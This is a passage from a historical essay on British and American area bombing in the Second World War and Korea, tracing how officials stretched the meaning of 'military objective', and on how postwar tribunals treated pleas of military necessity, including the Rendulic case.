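Other scientists disputed the numbers. Patrick Blackett, who directed research for the navy, thought the estimate six times too high. Sir Henry Tizard expected 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, and no more than a quarter of the bombs to land on target. Putting Tizard's figures into Cherwell's calculation reduces the tonnage to 70,000 and the number made homeless to between 7 and 14 million, about a third of the original claim. Cherwell replied that he had meant the calculation for the prime minister's convenience and not as statistical analysis. His psychological claims were weaker than his arithmetic. The full survey of Hull and Birmingham, which appeared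 in April, reported anxiety but no mass anti-social behaviour, and no measurable effect on health in either town.

The quarrel was over whether the bombers would cause enough destruction to justify the resources. In the surviving accounts, neither side argues about whether a house is a military objective. Cherwell noted that his calculation left out the inevitable damage to factories and communications in the same towns, treating it as a bonus on top of the destruction of homes. Sinclair, by contrast, told Parliament that damage to homes was the unavoidable result of attacking war industry.

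### What the public heard

The government openly acknowledged the destruction of German cities. After a thousand bombers attacked Cologne in May 1942, Churchill announced that Germany would receive the same "city by city from now on", and Harris spoke in similar terms that July. But ministers denied that this destruction was the aim. The Air Ministry's *Bomber Command* (1941), a booklet for the general public, has a chapter called "The Attack on Nazi Industry", and Sinclair was still telling Stokes in December 1943 that policy had not changed.

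Harris thought this unfair to his crews, and late in 1943 he demanded that the Air Ministry say openly what they were doing. Sir Arthur Street, its senior civil servant, replied that nobody had concealed the devastation of German cities. He said official statements rightly presented it as "the inevitable accompaniment of an all-out attack" on Germany's capacity for war and not as an end in itself. He added that it was desirable to provoke as little controversy as possible and to avoid conflict with religious and humanitarian opinion, because any public protest, "whether reasonable or unreasonable", would hamper the government.

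Harris rejected the idea that the devastation was a regrettable side effect of night bombing. "It is in fact produced deliberately," he wrote. His directive was to destroy the German economic system, which he took to include workers, houses and public utilities. He excluded children, invalids and the old, reasoning that they ate food and produced nothing, so they burdened the German war effort and attacking them would waste bombs. This version of distinction lacks the principle's purpose, because it spares people for being useless to the enemy. A bomb on a street of workers' houses could not spare them anyway.

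Gray may be right that Harris failed to grasp the ambiguity that leadership at the highest level requires, but Portal's note and the 1942 directive support Harris on the disputed question of fact. Street's letter is useful because he explained in it why the ministry preferred its own wording, and the reason had nothing to do with accuracy.

The most sustained public challenge came on 9 February 1944, when George Bell, the bishop of Chichester, spoke in the House of Lords. As Hansard (1944) records, he accepted attacks on war industry, and accepted that they would kill civilians, but he objected to the method. He said that bombers no longer aimed at particular factories but plotted a whole town and destroyed it area by area. He quoted the 1923 draft rules and *The Times*, which in June 1940 had admitted that German raids on large cities were always avowedly aimed at military or industrial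 targets, but had still called them "bound to be indiscriminate" because the crews flew so high. British crews were now bombing through solid cloud. Bell argued that there had to be a fair balance between means and purpose, and that obliterating a town because parts of it held military sites was "to reject the balance". This was the idea of proportionality, which no treaty contained as a rule for another 33 years.

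Lord Lang, a former archbishop of Canterbury, argued more narrowly that the raids on Hamburg, Frankfurt and Berlin went well beyond the declared policy, and that the government should either return to that policy or openly adopt the new one. He added that openly adopting it would probably draw much criticism that had so far gone unspoken.

Lord Cranborne, replying for the government, gave an assurance that the purpose was to halt war production and not to spread terror. But he went further than Sinclair had, saying that the great centres of administration, production and communication "are themselves military targets in a total war" and that paralysing their industries might require bringing the whole life of the cities to a standstill. He compared German cities with towns in the front line, which armies had always shelled. Portal had made the same argument about Essen in a private letter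 in September 1940, nearly three and a half years before it reached Parliament.

Cranborne also claimed that the Germans had destroyed Warsaw and Rotterdam before any British bomb fell on German soil. This was untrue, because the British had bombed Sylt two months before the attack on Rotterdam, although Sylt was among the most carefully chosen targets of the war.

### Dresden and the withdrawn minute

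On 26 January 1945 Churchill asked Sinclair whether Berlin and other large cities in eastern Germany were now "especially attractive targets". Sinclair answered the next day with a list that included Dresden, where severe bombing would disrupt the evacuation from the east and the movement of troops from the west. Harris doubted the value of attacking Dresden, but his bombers attacked it on 13 February and American bombers followed the next day. The raids wrecked much of the city and killed thousands of people.

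Dresden became a political problem because of an air force officer's press briefing in Paris. Afterwards, the Associated Press reported that Allied air chiefs had decided on "deliberate terror bombing" of German population centres. Censors soon suppressed the story in London, but on 6 March Stokes read the whole dispatch aloud in the Commons. Sinclair walked out as Stokes rose to speak, but replied later that day, denying that Britain was spending any effort on raids meant only to terrorise.

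Later that month Churchill sent the military chiefs a minute proposing a review of the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing terror, though under other pretexts". Portal sought the view of Harris, who called the phrase an insult to the Air Ministry and to the crews. Harris wrote that Dresden had been a mass of munitions works, an intact centre of government and a key transport point. Portal backed him. Churchill withdrew the minute and replaced it with one that did not mention Dresden.

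Although Churchill headed the government, I would give his word "pretexts" less weight as an admission than Portal's note of 1942. Churchill wrote after the controversy had begun, and two months earlier he had himself asked for attacks on the eastern cities. His complaint that the Allies would soon take over "an utterly ruined land" was about the occupation, not the law. The minute does show how he was prepared to describe the policy once Britain no longer needed it, and the air force acted quickly to have that description withdrawn.

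### Cause or cover

A wider reading of "military objective" probably did not cause the change, because it came after the bombing it permitted and officials did not rely on it when they argued for that bombing. The Air Ministry broadened its instructions in June 1940, when bombers had already been attacking oil plants and railways in the Ruhr for almost three weeks. Portal complained about targets with no houses around them two months before he called all of Essen a military objective.

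The return to oil in January 1941 is the best test in the record. Portal had already used an argument that would have justified bombing whole industrial towns. He put the towns second as soon as he believed his crews could hit oil plants, and he returned to bombing towns when he stopped believing it. His reading of the limits on bombing had not changed in between, so it cannot explain either move.

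Several other explanations are better, though none is complete. Daylight losses explain why the force flew at night but do little to explain what it aimed at.

Poor navigation explains more, because a force that could not find a factory had to attack something larger or give up attacking Germany. But it cannot fully explain Portal's note of February 1942. If bombs scatter over a mile or two around the aiming point, crews who aim at a dockyard on the edge of a town will hit some of it, a lot of water and some streets. If they aim at the middle of the town instead, they will hit less of the dockyard and many more houses. Bad aim is a reason for that change only if one already counts wrecked houses as a gain, as Portal had since July 1940.

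Reprisal explains the bombing of 1940 well. Webster and Frankland find a "positive eagerness" among leading ministers that the Germans should get as good as they gave, and they place the initiative with civilians, not with the air force. The raid on Mannheim was openly a reprisal. Reprisal explains the bombing of 1942 less well, because a reprisal is supposed to answer something the enemy is doing, and the long German campaign against British cities was over by then. Harris put the length of that campaign at ten months in *A message from the commander-in-chief of the British combat aircraft*, a leaflet addressed to the German people. The memory of it still helped to justify the bombing.

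Britain persisted with such a poor weapon because it had no other way to strike Germany. In September 1940 the chiefs of staff held that the army could not return to the Continent until blockade and bombing had worn Germany down. This was a reason to bomb Germany, even after the Butt Report, but it did not settle whether to aim at dockyards or the housing behind them.

On this evidence, the aiming point moved mainly because bombers missed smaller targets and officials held an untested belief about bombing's effect on morale. The wide legal reading mainly gave cover for a change that officials made for other reasons. But Street wanted the official wording because he thought protest would hamper the government, and Lang expected an honest statement to arouse critics who had kept quiet. If they were right, the wide reading made area bombing easier to continue.

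The files support only limited conclusions. Webster and Frankland relied on documents and hardly at all on participants' memories, and officers wrote those documents to persuade somebody. Portal was trying to change his orders, and Cherwell was defending the bomber programme against rivals for the same factories and men. Their papers show which arguments they expected to work. Gray remarks that if anyone in the ministry was cynical about the pre-war rules, he was sensible enough not to record it in the files. The debates of 1941 and 1942 contain almost no legal argument. Officials may have thought the law was on their side, thought it irrelevant, or preferred not to raise it on paper. The files also cannot show what the same men would have done under a clear and binding ban.

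### The case for the campaign

The strongest defence begins with Britain's position in the summer of 1940. France had fallen, Britain had no army on the Continent and no major ally in the fight, and without bombing Germany would have been left untouched at home. Gray, a retired air commodore, adds that the commanders remembered the trenches of the First World War and thought almost any way of shortening a war was better than repeating them. They also made the decision in small steps, each of which looked reasonable after the one before.

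After June 1941 Britain also had to consider the Soviet Union. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Of Airpower and Morality* (2006), an editorial against those who call the campaign a crime, argues that Stalin might have made a separate peace if he had thought his allies were sitting out the war. It quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who said the bombers had opened a second front long before the invasion of Europe. By his account they tied down 10,000 guns, hundreds of thousands of troops and half of Germany's electronics industry. Cranborne told the Lords in 1944 that 80 per cent of German fighter aircraft were in the west because of the raids. He asked Bell to think also of the people in occupied Europe, whom the Germans were starving and killing every day the war went on.

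These are serious arguments, and the last is the hardest to answer, because shortening the war by even a few weeks would have saved a great many lives. But they are better arguments for bombing Germany than for aiming at houses. Tizard accepted in 1942 that raids would tie down German defences, but he thought a much smaller offensive would be enough. A city needs anti-aircraft guns whether the bombers are aiming at its factories or its flats. The specific argument for area bombing was that it would break morale, but a history published by the Government of Canada finds that by the early autumn of 1943 the Germans were growing weary of the war without changing their behaviour in any profound or lasting way. Portal and Cherwell could not have known that in 1942, although there was a hint of it in the survey of Hull and Birmingham.

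The editorial also argues that no clear legal ban existed until 1977. Gray similarly argues that no law in force made the offensive either legal or illegal, while von Bernstorff and Mensching believe that the pre-war rules did restrict it. In Parliament, Sinclair and Cranborne defended the bombing for the wartime government by saying that the targets were military, and never claimed that there was no rule.

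## American records: from precision bombing to the burning of Japanese and Korean cities

The United States entered the Second World War with a bombing doctrine that seemed to exclude area bombing. Its air officers planned to fly by day, aim at individual factories and spare the surrounding streets as far as they could. By August 1945 American bombers had burned most of Japan's large cities, and from November 1950 they did the same in North Korea.

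### The industrial web

In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught that a modern economy is a web in which thousands of firms depend on a few suppliers of things like electricity, transport and bearings. They reasoned that bombers could halt the rest by destroying the right few plants. A 1942 air plan, *AWPD 42 Tab B G V*, applies this reasoning to railways. It lists fifteen locomotive repair shops with over 30 per cent of the available capacity in Germany and the occupied countries, and recommends concentrated attacks on selected marshalling yards "serving an industrial area".

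This theory limited the number of targets more than the kind. If everything in an economy is connected, a planner can describe almost anything as vital. A 1926 army textbook, which Davis quotes in *American Bombardment Policy against Germany, 1942–1945*, stated that the laws of war prohibited bombing political centres, but called them the "nerve centers of the nation" and likely targets in reprisal, especially since they tended to contain important factories. Not every officer was comfortable with this reasoning. *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* (Evangelista 2016) recounts that William Sherman wrote in the same year that making war on unarmed civilians was "particularly abhorrent", while Billy Mitchell, the best-known American advocate of air power, favoured attacks on civilian morale.

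The instructors presented the web as a way to win wars, not as an interpretation of the law, so an officer who abandoned it was changing tactics and had no legal objection to answer.

### One air force, two sets of rules

The US Eighth Air Force began bombing from England in July 1942. That November its commander, Carl Spaatz, adopted new British instructions for targets in occupied countries. These repeated Chamberlain's principles and added that crews were not to attack if they doubted their accuracy and a mistake might cause serious loss in a populated area. For Germany, Italy and Japan, the instructions set all this aside, except for the Red Cross conventions, because the enemy had adopted "unrestricted air warfare".

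Davis thinks strict compliance with the rules would have grounded the American heavy bombers, and the Americans did not comply strictly. The Belgian government protested that a raid on an aircraft repair plant in Antwerp in April 1943 had killed 1,200 civilians. But the rules did affect orders. Over occupied countries, crews could not choose their own alternative targets. In March 1944 General James Doolittle, who by then led the Eighth Air Force, issued an order that his staff had titled "Indiscriminate Bombing". It barred crews from bombing occupied countries unless they could see well enough for normal accuracy, but allowed them to attack any military target more than 50 miles inside Germany "under any conditions".

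### City raids in the Eighth Air Force's records

Cloud covers Germany for much of the year, and the American bombsight was useless when the bombardier could not see the ground. In September 1943 the Eighth Air Force obtained four radar sets from the RAF. Crews could use them to find a city through cloud but not a factory inside it, and because there were so few sets, one or two aircraft with radar had to lead formations of a hundred or more. The Eighth first used radar on 27 September, when it dropped 506 tons on an objective recorded as the "city of Emden". This was the first city raid it had ordered, and by Davis's count it launched more than one a week, on average, until the end of the war.

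Heavy losses also pushed the Americans toward broader targets. The New York Review of Books describes one daylight raid on two ball-bearing plants that cost sixty of some three hundred bombers. After the second costly attack on Schweinfurt, the centre of that industry, the orders for the next mission, on 18 October 1943, gave the primary target as "Duren, Center of City". As a secondary target, crews could bomb any German city they could see, provided this did not disrupt their fighter escort. In November the wording changed to "any industrial city", which excluded almost nothing, and later orders again allowed any city.

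Authorised area bombing peaked at 10,000 tons in July 1944. That summer Spaatz, now in charge of all American strategic bombers in Europe, resisted a British plan to break German morale. He won General Eisenhower's support for keeping the Americans on precision bombing, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

On 21 July Spaatz's deputy for operations, Frederick Anderson, denied in a memo any intention to bomb areas. The same memo authorised attacks through cloud where precision was impossible, including on marshalling yards "whether or not they are located in German cities". In August the Eighth recorded only 401 tons of area bombing.

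Davis tested whether practice had changed as much as the records. Known city raids typically involved more than 100 bombers, radar aiming and a load that was over one-fifth incendiary, so he searched for other raids with those features. He found 82, 70 of them after Anderson's memo. Some of that imbalance is to be expected, since the following winter was cloudy and the force had grown. The features also cannot prove what a commander intended in a particular raid. But incendiaries do little damage to railway track, so a heavy load of them is better evidence of intent than scattered bombs are.

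Historians disagree about how much area bombing the Americans did over Germany. Conrad Crane considers radar bombing more accurate than Davis does, so he estimates that there was less city bombing. *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* (Malloy 2007) places the deliberate shift to area bombing in late 1944 and early 1945, more than a year after Emden.

In October 1944 the Eighth Air Force put the wide reading of military objectives into its standing orders. Crews could attack a German town as a secondary target only if it contained or adjoined at least one military objective, but the list of objectives included railway lines, bridges and "any industrial plant". According to the order, towns large enough to show up on radar generally contained many of these, so crews could bomb them through cloud. Davis estimates that almost every German town of more than 50,000 people qualified. The order made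 a town a target because of the objective in or beside it, whereas the 1923 draft rules allowed crews to bomb an objective inside a town only if they could do so without bombing the town indiscriminately.

Anderson wrote in April 1945 that the Americans had never had a policy of area attacks on German cities, though inaccuracy had often turned radar raids into area bombing. But he had authorised the Emden raid himself, and two weeks after it he listed his target priorities as the German air force, then essential industries, then "the cities themselves".

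### Tokyo and the workshops

American B-29 bombers began attacking Japanese aircraft factories from high altitude in November 1944, but cloud and very strong winds spoiled most of the raids. Curtis LeMay took over the bombers in January, and on the night of 9 to 10 March 1945 he instead sent more than 300 aircraft to Tokyo at low altitude. About 280 of them dropped roughly 1,665 tons of incendiaries on one of the most crowded parts of the city. The fires burned nearly 16 square miles, destroyed more than 250,000 buildings and left about a million people homeless. The Tokyo police counted about 84,000 dead. Malloy puts the toll at as many as 100,000, and some estimates are higher.

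Officials justified burning Japanese cities by saying that Japan had scattered its war industry among houses. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had been promised that only precision bombing would be used, and he asked for an explanation after further raids on Tokyo in May. Henry Arnold, the head of the army's air forces, told him that Japanese workshops were small and close to their workers' homes, so bombers could not destroy them without harming more civilians than in Europe.

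This was partly true. The official American survey of the bombing found that home industry had almost disappeared from Japan's war economy by 1944, but that plants with fewer than 250 workers still accounted for half of Tokyo's industrial output. Arnold went further than Cherwell in one respect, because he treated homes as inseparable from the arms industry, where Cherwell had counted wrecked homes as a gain in themselves. Crews could not check from the air which streets had workshops.

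The workshops could justify burning particular districts, but LeMay's plans were broader. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the atomic bomb's development, reports that his air force meant to eliminate all major Japanese cities by 1 January 1946. The minutes of an April meeting on atomic targets described the air force as systematically bombing out cities, with the purpose of "not leaving one stone lying on the other". *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* (Conway-Lanz, 2014) reports that General Lauris Norstad, speaking for the air force, publicly denied that the burning of Tokyo marked any change in its policy of "pin-point" bombing.

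### Hiroshima as a military base

The summary of the Target Committee (1945) meetings of 10 and 11 May shows how scientists and officers chose cities for the atomic bomb. They wanted important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that blast could damage effectively and other bombers were unlikely to hit before August. Their first choice was Kyoto, an intellectual centre of a million people, whom the committee considered "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon". Their second was Hiroshima, which they described as an important army depot and port in an urban industrial area, with nearby hills that might focus the blast. Under a heading that put the word "military" in quotation marks, the members agreed that any small, strictly military objective should lie within a much larger area open to blast damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted.

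On 28 May the committee went further and decided to aim for the centres of the chosen cities. It would "neglect location of industrial areas" as aiming points because these areas were small and lay on the fringes (Malloy, 2009, *Four Days in May*). Portal had made much the same choice in February 1942, when he preferred built-up areas to dockyards.

Stimson did not know of this decision. On 16 May he had told President Truman that the rules for sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible" to any new weapon. On 29 May George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested to Stimson that the first bomb should fall on a large naval installation. If that failed, the United States could name several manufacturing areas and warn the people to leave. The next day Stimson demanded the target list and refused to approve it. He objected most strongly to Kyoto and kept it off the list until the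 end of the war.

The Interim Committee, a group of senior advisers on atomic policy, reached a compromise on 31 May. Stimson said that they "could not concentrate on a civilian area" but should make a profound impression on as many inhabitants as possible. James Conant, a chemist and science administrator, proposed a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed. By 21 June the committee was calling this a "dual target", according to an editorial note in Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945). The phrase meant a plant or base together with the homes around it, rather than an object that serves both civilians and armed forces. The committee wanted the homes included because they were "most susceptible to damage".

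The planners did not follow even this description. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic project, apparently never told Stimson or Conant that they were ignoring the war plants. At Hiroshima the crew aimed at a bridge in the city centre, and the main factories on the outskirts were largely undamaged. The second crew meant to bomb the arsenal at Kokura, but smoke hid it and they went on to Nagasaki, where the planned aiming point was in a residential district. Cloud forced a late change of aim, and the bomb happened to explode between two war plants, which matched Conant's description more closely than the Hiroshima attack had.

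Malloy, citing an American survey, puts immediate deaths at about 80,000 at Hiroshima and 35,000 at Nagasaki. The survey's figures were rough and left out later deaths from injuries and radiation. Other estimates vary widely.

He traces the choice of cities mainly to the weapon's design. From 1944, before the fire raids on Japan began, engineers at Los Alamos had been building a bomb to flatten light structures, and he concludes that the bomb was of little use against the targets Marshall wanted. But the Target Committee wrote in its notes on Kokura that a well-placed bomb would destroy the arsenal's solid buildings as well as weaker ones further away. This suggests that the design made cities attractive targets but not the only possible ones.

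Truman's understanding of the target is the most disputed point. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one", meaning soldiers and sailors and "not women and children" (reproduced in DocsTeach, *July 25, 1945*, 1945). Wellerstein (2018), in *A “purely military” target*, argues that Truman probably did not realise that Hiroshima was a city with a base in it. In his account, Stimson had stressed Kyoto's civilian character so heavily that Truman assumed Hiroshima, by contrast, was purely military. Malloy thinks instead that Truman was deceiving himself, helped by target reports that emphasised industry and troops.

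Either account could explain the diary, but neither excuses the broadcast of 9 August, in which Truman called Hiroshima "a military base", since he had looked at photographs of the destroyed city with Stimson the day before. That same day an official in the Office of War Information circulated a memo on identifying atomic targets as "military in character", because the new weapon created a "moral vulnerability". On 10 August Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express order and told his cabinet he did not like killing "all those kids".

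### Korea, November 1950

When the Korean War began in June 1950, Washington authorised General Douglas MacArthur, the United Nations commander, to bomb "purely military targets" in the North. In July his bomber commander, Emmett O'Donnell, asked to burn five industrial cities. MacArthur refused, though he accepted that bombs aimed at military targets would sometimes miss and kill people. Conway-Lanz attributes the restraint mainly to fear of provoking the Soviet Union rather than concern for civilians. Britain's early restraint had also been largely a matter of policy.

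In October General George Stratemeyer, who commanded the air forces under MacArthur, asked to burn Sinuiju, a city of more than 60,000 on the Chinese border. He argued that the city might become a temporary capital for the North Korean government and that a mass attack would have a "salutary" effect on the Chinese. MacArthur's headquarters replied that Washington's policy ruled this out unless the military situation clearly required it.

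On 3 November Stratemeyer again asked to burn Sinuiju. MacArthur refused, because he hoped to use the city's buildings himself, but he let Stratemeyer burn the town of Kanggye and, "as a lesson", any other towns Stratemeyer considered of military value. By that evening, with reports of more than 850,000 Chinese soldiers gathered in Manchuria, MacArthur had approved the burning of Sinuiju too. On 5 November he told Stratemeyer that every installation, facility and village in North Korea was now "a military and tactical target", except for hydroelectric plants and one city near the Soviet border. He then had a sentence added to Stratemeyer's written orders to the effect that all such places "can only be regarded as military installations".

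The limit was still "military targets", but within days the phrase had come to cover almost every building in the country, the fastest interpretive drift in the British or American record. MacArthur wrote the new meaning himself, and nobody in Washington overruled him. Teaching the enemy a lesson was also given as a reason first, and the military description came later. Stratemeyer had called Kanggye a communications centre and believed it held enemy troops. When he learned that reporters would accompany the raid, he prepared a statement about hostile troops and equipment, and he told Washington that the whole city had been a "virtual arsenal".

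On 8 November bombers dropped 500 tons of incendiaries on Sinuiju and destroyed 60 per cent of it. US Air Force assessments showed that eighteen of North Korea's twenty-two major cities had been at least half destroyed by the end of the war. These assessments measured damage to buildings, and the number of civilians killed remains very uncertain.

Press releases rarely mentioned towns. They reported strikes on "buildings", and by the autumn of 1951 the air force had claimed more than 145,000 of them. They also reported strikes on "the supply center of Hamhung", which could mean a depot in the city or the city itself. In August 1951 MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, suggested naming "more definite military targets", such as tanks, so that nobody could cite the releases as proof of wanton attacks on towns.

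Conway-Lanz finds no evidence that the generals, even in private, talked of aiming to kill civilians or of gaining anything from their deaths. He concludes that the norm against attacking civilians survived the war, though it gave Koreans little protection. That is a fair reading of what officers said. But a norm that forbids only the wish to kill civilians is very easy to keep, and Stratemeyer went ahead although he knew from his staff that the fires would endanger hospitals and prison camps.

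### Doctrine, technology and the pressure of war

British and American airmen started from different doctrines, and both ended up burning cities. This suggests that doctrine was a weak restraint, but the two cases were not independent. The US Eighth Air Force worked under Portal's general guidance from January 1943, got its first bombing radar from the RAF, and followed rules for bombing occupied countries that were written by the British.

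The Eighth Air Force ordered its first raid on a German city on the day it first used radar, so technology explains the timing well. But inaccuracy alone does not explain why crews bombed when they could not see the target. Over occupied countries in early 1944, crews with the same equipment had orders to keep their bombs on board in those conditions. Commanders chose to protect people in occupied countries this way, but not people in Germany.

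In Korea the technology hardly changed between July and November 1950. O'Donnell already had the bombers in July and knew how he wanted to use them. But then China entered the war, and the wider war Washington had feared began. This is the strongest evidence in either country's records that the pressure of war was the main reason the limits on bombing loosened.

Wording mattered less, but besides reassuring the public, it could also mislead officials. After Anderson's memo, far fewer city raids appeared in the records as such, so a headquarters that relied on those records would have thought the practice had nearly stopped. If Wellerstein is right, the word "military" also misled Truman, who had the most power to prevent the attack.

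Doctrine had some effect too. Spaatz resisted the British plan to attack German morale, and the Eighth Air Force went back to aiming by eye when the sky was clear. The US Army did not state the rule protecting civilians in its manual of land warfare until 1956, as Conway-Lanz points out, and the rule barred only attacks "directed exclusively against them". Read literally, that wording would have allowed a raid on any town with a rail yard.

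## Trials and treaties after 1945: how courts and states treated military necessity

On 8 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the four main Allies signed the charter of the tribunal that would try Germany's leaders at Nuremberg. Its list of war crimes included "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages, or devastation not justified by military necessity". Prosecutors could have charged the German bombing of Warsaw, Rotterdam, Belgrade or London under those words, but they did not do so at the main trial or at the twelve American trials that followed.

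### Why nobody faced charges for bombing

Telford Taylor, an American lawyer, helped prosecute the main trial and then led the prosecution in the other twelve. In 1949 he explained the omission. He wrote that Germany had bombed the first cities to suffer badly, but that the Allies had ruined German and Japanese cities as "deliberate policy", not in reprisal. To him, the ruins showed that bombing cities and factories had become "a recognized part of modern warfare as carried on by all nations". He thought a criminal court at Nuremberg could not usefully settle the legal and moral questions this raised. One of the later tribunals tried Field Marshal Hugo Sperrle, whose air fleet had bombed British cities, but on other charges, and acquitted him.

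Taylor's explanation was that practice had changed the law and that the victors could not fairly punish the losers for what the victors had also done. He repeated both claims in his 1970 book *Nuremberg and Vietnam*, writing that by 1945 there was "not much law left" on bombing civilian populations. The philosopher Marshall Cohen, in *Taylor's Conception of the Laws of War*, replied that a failure to punish does not make a rule invalid. He also pointed out that Taylor considered the bombing of Dresden and Nagasaki criminal, a view that is hard to defend if no law applied.

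The defendants at the main trial included Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. A 1930 treaty barred warships from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew somewhere safe. Radar and long-range aircraft had made it nearly suicidal for a submarine to surface and do this, and the American admiral Chester Nimitz testified that American submarines had not done it either. The judges held that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship pass, and that Dönitz had broken the rule, but they based none of his sentence on the breach.

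Taylor took this to mean that the rescue rule was no longer in force. Cohen's reading is more convincing, because the judges restated the rule in full and found a violation of it. In this way they upheld a rule that both sides had broken, and avoided punishing only the loser for it. They could have done the same for bombing, but they had no bombing charge to rule on.

Likewise, at the Tokyo trial of Japan's leaders, prosecutors did not raise Japan's bombing of Chinese cities. In March 1947 a majority of the judges also refused to hear evidence about the atomic bombs from a defence lawyer who argued that using them had violated the Hague regulations.

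### Ohlendorf's comparison

Defendants at Nuremberg raised the subject of bombing themselves. Otto Ohlendorf had led one of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that shot hundreds of thousands of Jews and others behind the eastern front. In October 1947, according to *Extracts from the Testimony of Defendant Ohlendorf*, he told the court that he could not think better of someone who killed a larger number of men, women and children by the "pushing of a button" than of men who had to shoot people individually for the same purpose.

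In the record of the Nuremberg Military Tribunal, a questioner cross-examining Ohlendorf asked whether it was fair to compare him with an airman who dropped bombs hoping not to kill children. Ohlendorf answered that aircraft had covered whole cities with incendiaries, block by block, and at Dresden had bombed the squares where people had fled. He said the crews could not have hoped to spare civilians, and that Allied leaders had announced that they expected terror to break German morale. His questioner conceded some truth in this, but asked whether people resisting German tyranny did not stand on a higher moral level.

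The judges conceded nothing and called the bombing of a city "an act of legitimate warfare", describing it in terms Sinclair could have used in Parliament. They wrote that an air force attacks railways, factories and ammunition plants, and that "houses along the tracks are hit". They added that the atomic bomb "was not aimed at noncombatants".

The judges were right to reject the comparison. As they pointed out, bombing stopped when a country surrendered, while the Einsatzgruppen killed Jews who were already in German hands, and the killing did nothing to weaken the enemy's forces. That argument holds whether or not the bombing was lawful. Their account of the bombing was wrong, since Portal had ordered his crews to aim at built-up areas and the Target Committee had chosen city centres over industrial districts. No prosecutor had charged anyone over the raids, and the judges heard no case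 against them. Their remarks are weak authority on the law of bombing, though they show that American judges had accepted the official description of it.

### Necessity as a defence

Schmitt (2010), in *Military Necessity and Humanity*, traces the plea of necessity to nineteenth-century German writers who held that the laws of war could lose their binding force in cases of extreme necessity. They called this doctrine *Kriegsraison*. American judges at Nuremberg rejected versions of it in three judgments of 1948.

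The defendants in the Hostages case were generals who had commanded German forces in the Balkans and Norway. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7*, the judges found that they had considered necessity "a matter to be determined by them" and a complete justification. The judges held that necessity did not justify breaking "positive rules", which are rules that contain no exception for it. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records that an army had to obey such rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war". When Field Marshal Wilhelm List asked for more troops to hold down Yugoslavia and Greece, the High Command told him to use harsher methods instead. In the judges' view, he could limit his operations or withdraw if lawful methods failed. The Coenca tribunal had reasoned similarly about night bombing.

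The directors of the arms firm Krupp pleaded that Germany's war economy had faced an emergency. In ICRC's *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, the judges answered that the laws of war were designed for emergencies, and that letting a state disregard them "at the sole discretion of any one belligerent" whenever it thought its position critical would abolish them. The judges in the High Command case against senior German officers similarly held that a right to do anything that helped to win would eliminate "all law from the conduct of war".

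The judges were far more lenient when a rule itself allowed for necessity, as Article 23(g) of the Hague regulations does, than when defendants pleaded necessity as an excuse for breaking a rule. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Wilhelm von Leeb and Thirteen Others* (1949) reports that the High Command judges allowed retreating commanders "a great deal of latitude" and convicted nobody of devastation, because they thought the prosecution had not produced enough tactical detail to prove it.

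### Finnmark and the test of honest belief

General Lothar Rendulic commanded the German army that retreated from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944, after Finland had made peace with the Soviet Union. His troops removed the population of the province of Finnmark and destroyed houses, bridges, harbours and telephone lines there, both inland and along the coast. The Soviet forces did not follow as far as he had feared.

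The Hostages judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction of Finnmark may have been unnecessary. But they said they had to judge the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic, and asked only whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment". Soviet troops could have pursued him by land or landed behind him, he had lost his best divisions, and darkness and cold had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges held that he could "honestly conclude" that urgent necessity justified the destruction, and acquitted him on this charge, though they convicted him on others. The main Nuremberg tribunal had earlier counted the order to burn Finnmark against his superior, General Alfred Jodl, who had passed it on from Hitler.

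Rendulic probably did not believe, as the judges thought he did, that burning the whole region was necessary. In the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), Nobuo Hayashi reports that historians and lawyers who re-examined the case concluded that Rendulic considered some destruction necessary but saw burning the whole region as a distraction from his retreat. The idea came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi governor of Norway, who did not want the Norwegian government in exile to return to a populated province. Hitler approved it on 28 October 1944, and Rendulic gave his orders the next day.

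The judges had heard some of this. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project, a witness who had served under Rendulic testified that "political reasons were also considered", but added that the officers had regarded the order as a military necessity. The prosecutors did not ask Rendulic why he had been as thorough in burning places the enemy was unlikely to reach as in burning places under threat. Hayashi writes that the judges appear to have taken Rendulic's account at face value.

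Lawyers now call the ban on hindsight the Rendulic rule. It is fair, because a commander cannot act on what a court learns three years later. But which facts count is a separate question from how well he must reason from them, and a court that tests only his honesty leaves the standard of reasoning almost entirely to him. The judges wrote that he had to consider "all the factors and existing possibilities", which suggests that they expected some care, but they never explained what made his information sufficient.

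According to Hayashi, modern law requires a mistake to be reasonable as well as honest, so an attacker who failed to check available information cannot use sincerity as a defence. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* notes that lawyers have disputed which kind of mistake excuses a defendant under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The two standards are easy to confuse. Hayashi's essay quotes the crucial sentence twice, once correctly and once with "reasonably conclude" in place of "honestly conclude".

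That one word matters a great deal for a self-judging limit, where outside review is the main safeguard. A reviewer who asks only about honesty has to judge the state of mind of the party bound by the limit, and that party holds most of the evidence. An officer who orders no reconnaissance also fares better under an honesty test, because he has fewer facts to contradict his belief. Cherwell seems to have sincerely believed that wrecking houses would break German morale. Under a test of honesty, the review would end there, but under a test of reasonableness, the reviewer would also ask why he had not waited for the full survey of Hull and Birmingham.

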